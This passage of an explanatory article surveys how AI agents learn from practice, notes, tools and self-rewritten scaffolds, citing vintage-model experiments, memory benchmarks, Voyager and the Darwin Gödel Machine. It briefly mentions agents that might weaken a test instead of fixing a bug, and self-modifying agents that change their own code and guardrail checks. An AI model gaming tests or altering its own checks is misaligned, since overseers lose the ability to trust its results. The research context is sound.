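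The commenter's best argument is that reinforcement learning could train models to do this. If a model is rewarded for solving long problems, training will favour explanations that help it later, perhaps analogies suited to its own early layers. It could also learn to notice when an explanation hasn't helped and try another. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it. The made-up-word experiments give the idea some support, since practice taught models to use definitions when exposure had not, but joining two endings is a very shallow form of understanding.

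Changing the architecture might also help. One reader proposed letting the first layer see the last layer's activations for the previous token, so that the model wouldn't have to reduce a rich internal result to a single token. Byrnes accepts that a network with a large enough running memory could in principle imitate changing weights, but he doubts that training would produce such a network or that anyone could afford to run it.

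The limit on serial steps is real, but Byrnes hasn't shown that it rules out learning a concept like this one. Nobody knows how many layers it takes to use an unfamiliar concept after a good explanation. A model without linear algebra might still have functions, coordinates and graphs in its weights, and an explanation that built on those could take a much shorter route than a textbook. Byrnes supports his prediction by noting that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pre-training data, which he would expect if models understood only what was in it. But companies would also do that if learning from context worked but was slower or more expensive.

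### A model from 1930 tries to write Python

Nobody appears to have published the linear algebra experiment. The best-known approximation uses "vintage" models, which are trained only on old text. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented one called talkie-1930 in *Introducing talkie*. They trained this 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They also trained a modern twin on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

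Digital computers didn't exist in 1930, so the team tested whether the model could learn to program from examples. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in its context window and asked it to write new ones from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The measure, pass@100, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once. If a model has a chance $p$ of success on each independent attempt, its chance of passing is

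$$1-(1-p)^{100}.$$

A model that gets a function right in only 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of getting it right at least once in 100 attempts, which is all pass@100 requires. Pass@100 is therefore a poor measure of how useful the model is as a programmer, but a good way to detect slight ability.

Even by this lenient measure, the vintage models did far worse than modern ones of the same design, though their scores rose slowly but steadily as the models grew. Every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions. It may have, but people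 were using ciphers and subtraction long before 1931, so the model was applying an old idea in an unfamiliar notation. It also had 100 attempts, so it could have changed the right character by luck.

The experiment has flaws that could bias the Python scores in opposite directions. Some later text got past the team's filter, and Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned about Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. If material about computing also got through, the Python scores are too high. Poor scanning probably made them too low. For a given amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

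Size is a bigger problem. The model is tiny by current standards, and its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, lists a context window of 2,048 tokens, which is a few pages of text and too short for a textbook. Talkie also couldn't be used for Byrnes's own experiment, because mathematicians were already writing about matrices in the nineteenth century.

Developers later fine-tuned talkie (trained it further) on 100,000 records of AI agents repairing software. The resulting model, *talkie-1930-coder*, solved 4.48% of the problems in one version of SWE-bench Verified, a test made from bug reports in real software projects. That score is low, but talkie had managed only one-line programs and small edits when its examples were in the prompt. The comparison is loose, because 100,000 records provide far more to learn from than the few examples that fit in a prompt.

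The novelist Robin Sloan tried a test that needs no programming. In the late 1930s, Claude Shannon showed that electric circuits correspond to George Boole's logic, which became a foundation of computing. Sloan (2026), *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, describes asking the model whether such a correspondence might exist. It replied "I think not", and added that logic could not be illustrated by electricity. Sloan says this wasn't a fair test, since nobody had trained talkie to reason at length. His question is also harder than Byrnes's in one respect, because Shannon had to find the connection, while the model in Byrnes's experiment only has to understand a book.

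*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probabilities they gave to possible answers, but they couldn't match commercial models at writing their own answers. Such models may therefore have learned more than their replies suggest.

A larger model would be a better test. The talkie team planned to release one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026, and thought they could find enough old text to train one at the level of the original ChatGPT. In September their announcement still described the GPT-3-level model as forthcoming. Other groups have built vintage models, including *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which was trained on Polish text from before 1918. But talkie is the largest of those compared in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026),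 the smallest of which has 340 million parameters.

### Removing one concept at a time

Researchers can also remove a single concept from the training data. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) did this with the number zero in *Nothing from Something*. They trained models the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 10,000 sums such as 4+9−8+8=13. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10 or 20, never on its own. The models then had to solve problems such as 3−3 and 2+6+0.

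None of them generalised to zero, and neither did two open models with about a billion parameters. But when 64 of the training sums included zero, a model that had first learned English got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. Learning English first roughly halved the number of examples needed, even though the researchers had removed digits and mathematical symbols from the text.

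The models acquired zero only when their weights changed, which fits Byrnes's view. But nobody explained zero to them in a prompt, and they had no opportunity to reason in writing, so the experiment doesn't test the reply that a model could explain a concept to itself. It's also unclear how much of the difficulty came from the idea of nothing. When Zeng and colleagues withheld other digits, the middle ones were easiest and nine was also very hard, so the models may have been better at filling a gap between familiar numbers than at going past the end of the range.

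Tests with unfamiliar programming languages come closer to giving a capable model a textbook. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested models on languages almost absent from training data, with either examples or relevant documentation in the prompt. The added text helped with simple tasks but much less with hard ones, and changing the same models' weights worked better. A new programming language mostly expresses familiar ideas in unfamiliar notation, so it should be easier to learn from a manual than linear algebra would be. The result therefore somewhat supports Byrnes's view, though it is weak evidence about models specially trained to learn from text.

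A good test would also check whether the model can use the concept in a form that the text didn't show. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) tested this with fine-tuning, which changes the weights. After fine-tuning on nine examples, all in Python, capable models could also write invented algorithms in other programming languages, while a control model could write them only in Python. The same test would work for a concept that appears only in the model's context window.

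Much valuable work may not require a deep new concept. The commenter who defended written explanations also argued that a model which knows the well-developed ideas AI research already has from statistics, optimisation and computer science could make a lot of progress without adding many more. The freight company's agent similarly needs no deep new concept, since a note can explain its closed-but-paused condition in a sentence, using ideas any programmer knows. Byrnes's limit, if it exists, would matter most in a field where the basic ideas are new and each depends on several others.

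## How much do agents improve with practice and notes?

The freight agent's employer will care more about how much the agent improves with experience than about deep new concepts. Several research groups measured this improvement directly in 2026 and found that agents get better with practice, sometimes by a lot, but that the gains depend heavily on how an agent stores its experience and often level off early.

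### From an attempt to a useful note

An agent with a memory system attempts a task, gets feedback, writes down a lesson and looks it up when a similar task arrives. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this process in a simulated bank, where an agent handles requests from customers played by another model. The bank's rules are spread over about 700 policy documents, which the agent has to search. An attempt succeeds only if it leaves the bank's database in exactly the right state.

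During a conversation the agent can search its memory but can't add to it. When the conversation ends, a checker reports whether the attempt succeeded. In one version of the experiment the agent gets only this verdict, while in another it also sees the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The agent then reviews the conversation and writes one rule, such as "when a customer reports a card stolen abroad, freeze it before ordering a new one". It files the rule under a question that a future agent might ask. In later conversations the agent decides when to search the memory, although a reminder with the customer's first message encourages it to search.

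Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without a memory, 10.3% when it learned from verdicts, and 17.0% when it learned from corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

Which model learned more depends on the measure. Mistral's success rate rose 2.6-fold and Sonnet's only 1.6-fold, but Mistral started from almost nothing. Asawa and colleagues use a normalised gain, which divides the improvement over the stateless baseline by the most the system could have improved:

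$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{stateful}} - \bar{r}^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{stateless}}}.$$

For Mistral this is $(0.170 - 0.064)/(1 - 0.064)$, or about 11%. For Sonnet it is $(0.397 - 0.248)/(1 - 0.248)$, or about 20%. By this measure Sonnet, the stronger model, learned nearly twice as much as Mistral.

The study has some weaknesses. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, they ran each condition once, and the agents repeated the same tasks. A correction also contains the answer, so an agent could improve just by storing it. The researchers reply that the notes were general enough for another model to use. Mistral succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Sonnet's notes, far more than with its own, and Sonnet succeeded in 31.4% with Mistral's. This is good evidence that a new model can use an old agent's notes, but it doesn't show that the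 notes contain anything broader than answers to particular requests, because a written answer would transfer too.

The agents tried every task once before repeating any, so by the later tasks the memory already held lessons from dozens of others. Yet the agents did about as well on first attempts with a memory as without one. Tablan and colleagues suggest that little carries over because each task depends on its own rule. The agents learned to handle particular situations, which would be useful to a bank, but there is no sign that they became better at banking in general.

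### Practice on related tasks

The tasks in Continual Learning Bench differ but share a hidden structure. One set has 40 questions about a database of product reviews, which has cryptic table names and lists prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of these queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so the agent also has to discard part of what it has learned. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep early mistaken beliefs even when feedback contradicted them.

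Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its full history in the context window, learned the most of any system tested. Its normalised gain across the six domains was 25.4%, meaning it achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. It learned quickly in sales forecasting and in monitoring radio channels, but hardly at all in poker, bug fixing or studies of disease outbreaks. Experts had confirmed that the disease data contained a pattern, but no system found it, and coincidental correlations seem to have misled them.

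The benchmark also compared ways of carrying experience from one task to the next. GPT-5.4 had the widest range of results:

| What GPT-5.4 carried forward | Normalised gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts, with the ten most relevant retrieved (Mem0) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| One long conversation, compressed as it grew (Codex) | 14.6% | $27.20 |
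| A playbook updated after each task (ACE) | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Its own notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Mem0, a purpose-built memory system, only matched keeping the full history in the context window, and ACE did much worse at more than three times the cost. Sonnet 4.6 also gained less with a notepad than with its full history, 18.2% against 25.4%. But when the environment changed, Sonnet with a notepad carried over more useful knowledge than any other system, while GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost none and had to relearn from the new tasks.

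Plain history also did well in a set of games, though less consistently. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps an office worker get promoted, but hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times. Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 points with no memory of earlier plays, 48.0 with a full record of them, and only about 40 with two methods that turned each play into written lessons. Claude Opus 5 averaged 36.6 without memory and 48.2 with the full record, but it scored slightly higher, 48.8, with written lessons from a method called Reflexion, and 51.3 with EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions after each play. The advantage of plain history therefore seems to depend on the model.

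The scaffold mattered more than any of these methods. In Claude Code, where the model can choose when to reread old feedback, run a calculation or check a plan, Opus 5 averaged 62.3. Li and colleagues think the scaffold helped partly because developers train models in their own scaffolds.

In the paper, the best human players reached higher peak scores than any agent, 84.3 against 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. But the human figure uses the best of 21 to 30 students in each game. The top five students averaged 75.1, so over a handful of plays the best agents now compare well with good human players. People varied their strategies more, while agents were more likely to find something that worked and repeat it. After a bad round, people set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

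Li and colleagues changed the characters, objects or layouts between plays but kept the rules the same, to test whether agents had learned the rules or just the winning moves. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per play when the game stayed the same but only 2.2 when it changed. Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.1 to 3.5. Some agents remembered which menu position had worked and chose it again after the menu changed. The freight agent would make a similar mistake if it noted that restarting a particular server fixed a fault, but not why.

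### Why tidying notes can make them worse

A summary can turn one bad result into a general rule. In the game GemForge, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, Opus 5 with EvoTest instructed itself to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the raw record could have seen that it had tried only one combination.

The problem gets worse when an agent keeps revising its summaries. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without notes. The model then worked through the same puzzles repeatedly, seeing the correct solution to each one before updating its notes. After ten rounds, it could solve only slightly more than half.

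Choosing puzzles that a model has just solved can exaggerate a fall like this, because some of the successes may have been lucky. But notes that the model wrote in a single pass left its accuracy at 100%, so luck can't explain much of the difference. A larger experiment had a fairer starting point, using 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least once in ten runs without notes. The model succeeded in 58.5% of attempts without notes, 55.1% after one round of note-taking and 38.5% after ten. By then it failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten runs.

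Each revision is a copy that can lose something. If a note has a 98% chance of keeping some important detail each time the agent rewrites it, the chance that the detail survives 50 rewrites is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

The freight agent might start with a note to round up weights on invoices from before March. After a few edits, the note might be just "round up weights", which is wrong for every new invoice. Zhang and colleagues found that agents merged lessons from unrelated tasks, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and wrote rules that fitted a few examples too closely. In a simulated household, lessons about moving an object to a new place interfered with tasks in which the agent had to clean the object first.

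The researchers separated the causes by restricting what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes. Its accuracy was 43.2% with ordinary revision, 50.0% when it could add notes but not edit old ones, and 70.0% when it also couldn't see the old notes while writing. Old mistakes had evidently been influencing the new notes. Accuracy was 76.6% when the model kept the raw records and wrote no summaries, so even the first summary lost useful information. When it could delete notes but not edit them, accuracy was 64.0%, which suggests that deleting a bad note is safer than trying to repair it.

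More capable agents with full control over their notes had the same trouble. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without notes, peaked at 58% with them, and fell to 48% by step 400. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, peaked at 80% with them, and fell to 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro also ended below where it started. This is a serious problem for the argument that accumulated learning could take a system far beyond its training, because that argument depends on knowledge becoming more useful as it accumulates.

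An agent can avoid some of the damage by keeping the original records alongside its summaries. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose, the agents mostly kept raw records and seldom summarised. But a full record eventually outgrows the context window, and the agent can then select the wrong parts of it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that an old summary can displace newer evidence because it matches the search better.

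Some kinds of organised memory work better than a growing log. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an agent that won a card game in which frontier models had repeatedly failed. The agent never sees its chat history. Instead, before each decision, the scaffold gives it a fresh selection of information from a fixed set of categories. However, people designed those categories for the game, and an agent in an unfamiliar job would have to work out what was worth recording.

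### Are models getting better at taking notes?

Some of these failures may happen because the models are bad at taking notes, and newer models appear to be better at it. Anthropic had two of its models play the original Slay the Spire with and without a memory file. The file improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's, and Fable also reached the final act three times as often. Anthropic didn't publish the scores, so the file's benefit to Fable could be large or small.

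A much longer board game provides better evidence. In Earthborne Rangers, a player builds a deck of cards and explores a wilderness, and the test counts how many of 21 objectives the player achieves. One playthrough takes an experienced human two to four hours. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, even though they were encouraged to take notes. The models tried few kinds of deck and kept making the same tactical mistakes. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models had difficulty using good notes as well as writing them. A more detailed guide later helped more.

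By October, newer models were gaining more from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's best score in the last two of ten playthroughs with its best score when it gets only two playthroughs in total. Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. Earlier models had gained roughly nothing. Epoch AI also observed that more capable models took better notes.

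Five objectives out of 21 is a substantial gain from eight practice games. But when Epoch AI extended the test to 18 playthroughs, the extra practice made little difference, and Epoch dropped the longer version in September. It had not reported such a test for Opus 5.5, so the newest models might keep improving for longer. An outside audit of the benchmark found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes, which could explain why practice stopped helping.

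Developers can also train a system to manage its memory. Projects such as Memory-R1 and Mem-α train models to decide what to store and when to update it. In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave the main model unchanged and train a small additional model to judge which notes to trust on a given task. The task matters because a note about a method that works on small problems may be harmful on large ones.

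Their estimator also takes account of how much evidence there is. It represents the chance that a note will help as a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability. In the simplest version, a note with $s$ successes and $f$ failures has an expected chance of helping of

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

A note that worked the only time it was used gets a score of about 67%, while one that worked 97 times out of 100 gets about 96%. Ranking them by raw success rate would put the first note ahead, with 100% against 97%. To find out whether a note helped, the system runs the task again without it and compares the results. Xu and colleagues report improvements in reasoning and programming, where answers are easy to check. The freight agent can seldom run the same week twice to see whether a note made the difference.

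### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar world

An agent in a new environment has to find the rules before it can write them down. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find rules, using 70 text games in which the player isn't given the rules or goals. In one game, characters called Knaves start telling the truth when Knights outnumber them. Many of the games have a sandbox for experimenting. Most are short enough for the whole history to fit in the context window, so the test depends little on long-term memory.

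Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. With a short description of each game's rules, Gemini won 69. The description contained no strategy, so Gemini could play nearly all of the games once it knew the rules, and its difficulty was in working them out. For each game, at least one person won on their first attempt. This is a demanding standard for a single model, especially as many of the players were keen on puzzles.

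These scores are rising quickly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, guessed in *Import AI 469* that models would match humans on DiG-bench by mid-2027. GPT-6 Astra has since won 19 of the 21 public games without a special scaffold, though the other 49 games are private.

The change has been even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games on coloured grids in which the player must also discover the rules and the goal. Its main score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions that takes compared with a person playing for the first time. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in its March 2026 paper *ARC-AGI-3*, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according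 to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

This rise from March to November came from training new models, not from one system teaching itself over eight months. The models that scored under 1% in March would start the same games today with the same weights and no memory of having played. Developers replaced them with models that were better at learning an unfamiliar game, and some of those may also have trained on similar games after the test came out. Each model does learn while it plays, since it has to use what it discovers on early levels to complete later ones. Future models may therefore make much better use of experience than today's do, but there is still little evidence that one system can keep improving for months.

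A better scaffold can also greatly improve the same model's performance. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write a game's rules as a program that predicts what each action will do. The scaffold runs the program against every move so far and reports any wrong predictions. The agent can then use the program to search for a plan without using moves in the real game. When the agent carries out the plan, the scaffold stops it at the first wrong prediction so that it can correct the program before continuing. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, where it could already keep notes and run code. With Schema, it scored 99.2% and used 57% as many actions as the human players.

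In a further test on ten hard games, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with Schema and 58.8% when it had to describe the rules in prose instead of as a program. On one level about fitting rotating pieces together, it took 279 actions with a program and 1,219 with prose. A program makes a definite prediction about every move, so one wrong prediction exposes a fault, whereas an agent can keep a vague description of how pieces connect through many failures because it is unclear exactly what the description predicted. The scaffold also keeps the full history, so a revision that fixes a new problem can't break what the agent already understood without being noticed.

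However, humans designed Schema, and these games suit it unusually well because they provide a complete record of every move and show the result of each action immediately. Part of the freight agent's work is similar. A program that predicts the output of the nightly billing run would be easy to check against old invoices. Predictions about which customers will complain would take much longer to test, and a program could fit all the past complaints and still be wrong about the next one.

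## What do agents gain by building their own tools?

Suppose the freight agent has a note on how to convert shipment weights before it sends an invoice. For each invoice, it has to interpret the note and follow every step. If it writes a script instead, the conversion works the same way every time. The agent can test the script on last year's invoices and call it from a second script that checks the nightly billing run. Tools can therefore build on each other, with less of the drift that degrades notes when an agent keeps rewriting them.

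Agents do much better in unfamiliar games when they can write tools as well as notes, rather than notes alone. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two models played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% with a fixed scaffold, 59.3% when it could update a memory, and 77.5% when it could also write tools and change other parts of its scaffold. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1% to 25.9% and then 38.2%, so most of its gain came from the last step. In one game, Terra scored 11.8% with the fixed scaffold and 100% when it could rewrite everything. The last step also let the agents write skills, which can be plain instructions, so code may not account for the whole gain.

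A script can also be wrong in the same way every time. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes small programs to check whether another agent's actions are dangerous. When a language model inspected the new programs, it found security flaws in more than 20% of them on average. A separate auditing agent removed most of the flaws. With DeepSeek, for example, the share of flawed tools for programming tasks fell from about 45% to 8%.

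### Voyager's skill library

The best-known early agent to build its own tools is Voyager, which plays Minecraft. Players of this game gather materials and craft tools, starting with wood and working up to stone, iron and diamond. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager around GPT-4 without changing the model's weights.

Voyager has GPT-4 propose a task that suits the agent's inventory, surroundings and record so far, such as crafting a stone shovel. GPT-4 then writes a program for the task and runs it in the game. If the program fails, GPT-4 revises it using the error messages and the game's feedback, for example that the agent needs two more planks. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. If it is, Voyager stores the program in a skill library with a description of what it does. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task. For each new task, a search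 of the library returns the five most relevant programs, which GPT-4 can use as parts of a longer one.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods. It was the only agent to craft a diamond tool, though it did so in just one of three runs. Without the library, its progress tended to level off in the later stages.

The researchers then put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks. With the library it completed all of them in every trial, in about 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library it needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed one of its three attempts at a diamond pickaxe. Another agent, AutoGPT, completed none of the tasks on its own but completed three of the four at least once with Voyager's library.

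Other parts of the system mattered at least as much as the library. Voyager found 93% fewer items when its tasks came in random order and 73% fewer when it didn't check whether it had completed them. It found 5.7 times as many with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had learned a lot about Minecraft in training, which helped it propose sensible tasks. Voyager is therefore better evidence that an agent can build new skills on old ones than that it can master a field its training left out.

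### An agent that rewrites its own code

Voyager could add programs to its library but couldn't change the loop. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its own scaffold. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

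The process starts with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files. A separate model reads the record of a failure and suggests one improvement. The agent makes the change to its own code, which produces a new agent, and the system tests that agent on programming problems. It keeps every version that can still edit code, because a poor version may lead to a good one. To choose which version to modify next, it gives each a weight of

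$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of problems that the version solves and $n$ is the number of working versions already derived from it. A version that solves half the problems and has nine working offspring gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as a version that solves 20% and has none. This stops the search from putting all its effort into the current leader.

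Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The improvements included viewing a few lines of a file instead of all of it, editing more precisely, and trying a problem several times before choosing an answer.

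These changes carried over to other models. The scaffold developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19% to 59.5% and o3-mini from 23% to 33%. It also doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot, although the scaffold from the Polyglot run added only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a later system of the same kind, also produced scaffolds that helped on other benchmarks and with other models. But human engineers had already built a scaffold that performed about as well, OpenHands, which scored 51% with the same model on the same SWE-bench problems.

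The experiment also tested whether the gains compound. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so a better coding agent couldn't help make the next one. That version's gains tapered off quickly, while the full system kept improving. This is some evidence that better tools helped the agent build better tools, though the full system also cost about twice as much to run.

Even the full system relied on a fixed procedure for suggesting improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewrite that procedure too. After practising on paper reviews and robot training, the agent was better at producing new agents that grade mathematics, and nearly all of this benefit came from its improved procedure. For instance, it had given itself a lasting memory and a way to track performance. The researchers don't consider this proof of unbounded or self-accelerating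 improvement, because the model, tasks and tests stayed fixed.

### Stronger models have less to fix

Newer models start from much higher scores. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) gave each of four models a 49-line scaffold and let the model rewrite any part of it. Each model used its scaffold to attempt a batch of 60 tasks, read the records and then revised the scaffold. After five rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 had each gained about five points on new tasks from the same benchmarks. This put them level with Codex and Claude Code, which professional engineers built.

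Much of the improvement came from preventing breakdowns. The starting scaffold didn't limit the length of a command's output, so one careless search could overfill the context window and end the task. On five held-out benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's new scaffold raised its average score from 58.5% to 70.9%, but most of that gain came from a single benchmark, where shortening the output raised its score from 34% to 90%. Sol gave no fewer wrong answers than before. By contrast, more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from tasks it had previously answered incorrectly.

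Two other systems change how the search for better versions works. ELITE, introduced in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), doesn't test new versions on benchmark tasks during the search. It still scored 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 88.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses versions by how well their descendants are likely to perform (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). This suggests that a search can work without benchmark scores to guide it, at least in programming.

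*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to produce improvements that carry over to other benchmarks. The system compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and writes a rule that takes effect in similar situations. One rule makes the agent check any change to a test against the task's requirements, in case the change weakens the test instead of fixing the bug. The system discards rules that take effect in nearly every run or that depend on the solution to one particular task. It practised on 100 tasks, three times each, before the researchers tested it on different benchmarks.

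| Source and model | Test | Before | After | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% | About $22,000 |
| Xu, GPT-5.6 Sol | Five mixed benchmarks | 55.7% | 60.6% | $203 to $650 |
| Xu, GLM-5.3 | Five mixed benchmarks | 53.8% | 59.0% | $290 |
| Xu, GPT-5.6 Luna | Five mixed benchmarks | 46.5% | 37.2% | $42 |
| Ren and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 85.6% | About a ninth of the Darwin Gödel Machine's time |
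| Xia and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSWE | 73.2% | 76.4% | 300 practice runs |
| Xia and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.9% | 95.5% | 300 practice runs |

A short formula shows why strong agents are harder to improve. If an agent solves a share $p_0$ of its tasks, and a change rescues a share $r$ of its failures but spoils a share $q$ of its successes, the net gain is

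$$\Delta = (1-p_0)\,r - p_0\,q.$$

On DeepSWE, the TransHarness rules turned about 48% of failures into successes and about 13% of successes into failures. These rates raise the score of an agent that starts at 73% by about three points, but would lower the score of one that starts at 90% by seven. Xia and colleagues tried three rival methods from the same starting point. All three fixed a similar number of failures but caused more new ones, so two gained only 0.3 points and the third lost 4.1.

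### Do the gains keep coming?

Some reported gains come from having more attempts. An agent that improves its scaffold on a set of problems tries those problems repeatedly, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared rewriting the scaffold with making five attempts at each problem using the original one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, repeated attempts raised the average score of three models from 67.6% to 82.0% when the benchmark's own tests were used to pick out a correct answer. Rewriting the scaffold raised it only to 69.7%. On problems that weren't used to improve the scaffold, the new scaffolds averaged 63.2%, the same as the original.

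Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the method from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which had reported gains on a second benchmark and with three other families of models. They turned off the part that looks up existing scaffolds, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two papers. They also found that rewriting without any test results lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. ELITE's large gain without scores may therefore depend on its method or its lower starting point.

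Some results suggest that the improvements run out. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol added 262 lines of code in the first round, then 91, 54, 32 and 20. Xu had set a limit that shrank each round, but Sol stayed well below it. All four models also concentrated on a few kinds of repair, and none built a skill library or a memory, although their instructions suggested both. TransHarness, however, was still improving when its practice ended. It lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 points after 25 practice tasks but raised it by 3.2 points after 100, mainly by spoiling fewer tasks that would otherwise have succeeded.

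In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh (2026) argue that if an agent can reach only a fixed set of changes, returns must diminish, and that new tools might enlarge the set. They propose an experiment to test this but haven't run it. The best evidence for their idea is still that the Darwin Gödel Machine outperformed the version with a fixed modifier. The results for EVOLVE are less encouraging. It reused old tools in more than half of cases on average, but when Yang, Liu and colleagues removed the step that combines old tools with new ones, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

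The model's weights also limit what it can build. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than Sol, made its own scaffold nine points worse. It added code that deletes old messages when a conversation gets long, which removed information it needed and made its runs longer. Luna mistook the longer runs for pointless repetition and cut the history it kept even further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The process never compared the new version's score with the old one's, so the mistake went uncorrected.

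Training can raise this limit. In *Learning to Self-Evolve*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to rewrite the instructions for a task after seeing the results. On database questions, its instructions raised accuracy from 57.2% to 67.3%, while GPT-5's instructions raised it to 65.2%. The experiment tested instructions rather than tools, but it suggests that self-improvement is partly a skill that developers can train into a model.

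A better model can also make an old scaffold unnecessary. The Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks to improve from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78% on a sample of that benchmark in Xu's simple 49-line scaffold, and it scored the same in a scaffold it had rewritten itself. Models may have seen some of these problems in training, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. An old scaffold can even hinder a better model. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a scaffold that had grown without restrictions scored only 30% with a stronger model, whose longer reasoning added to an already overloaded context window.

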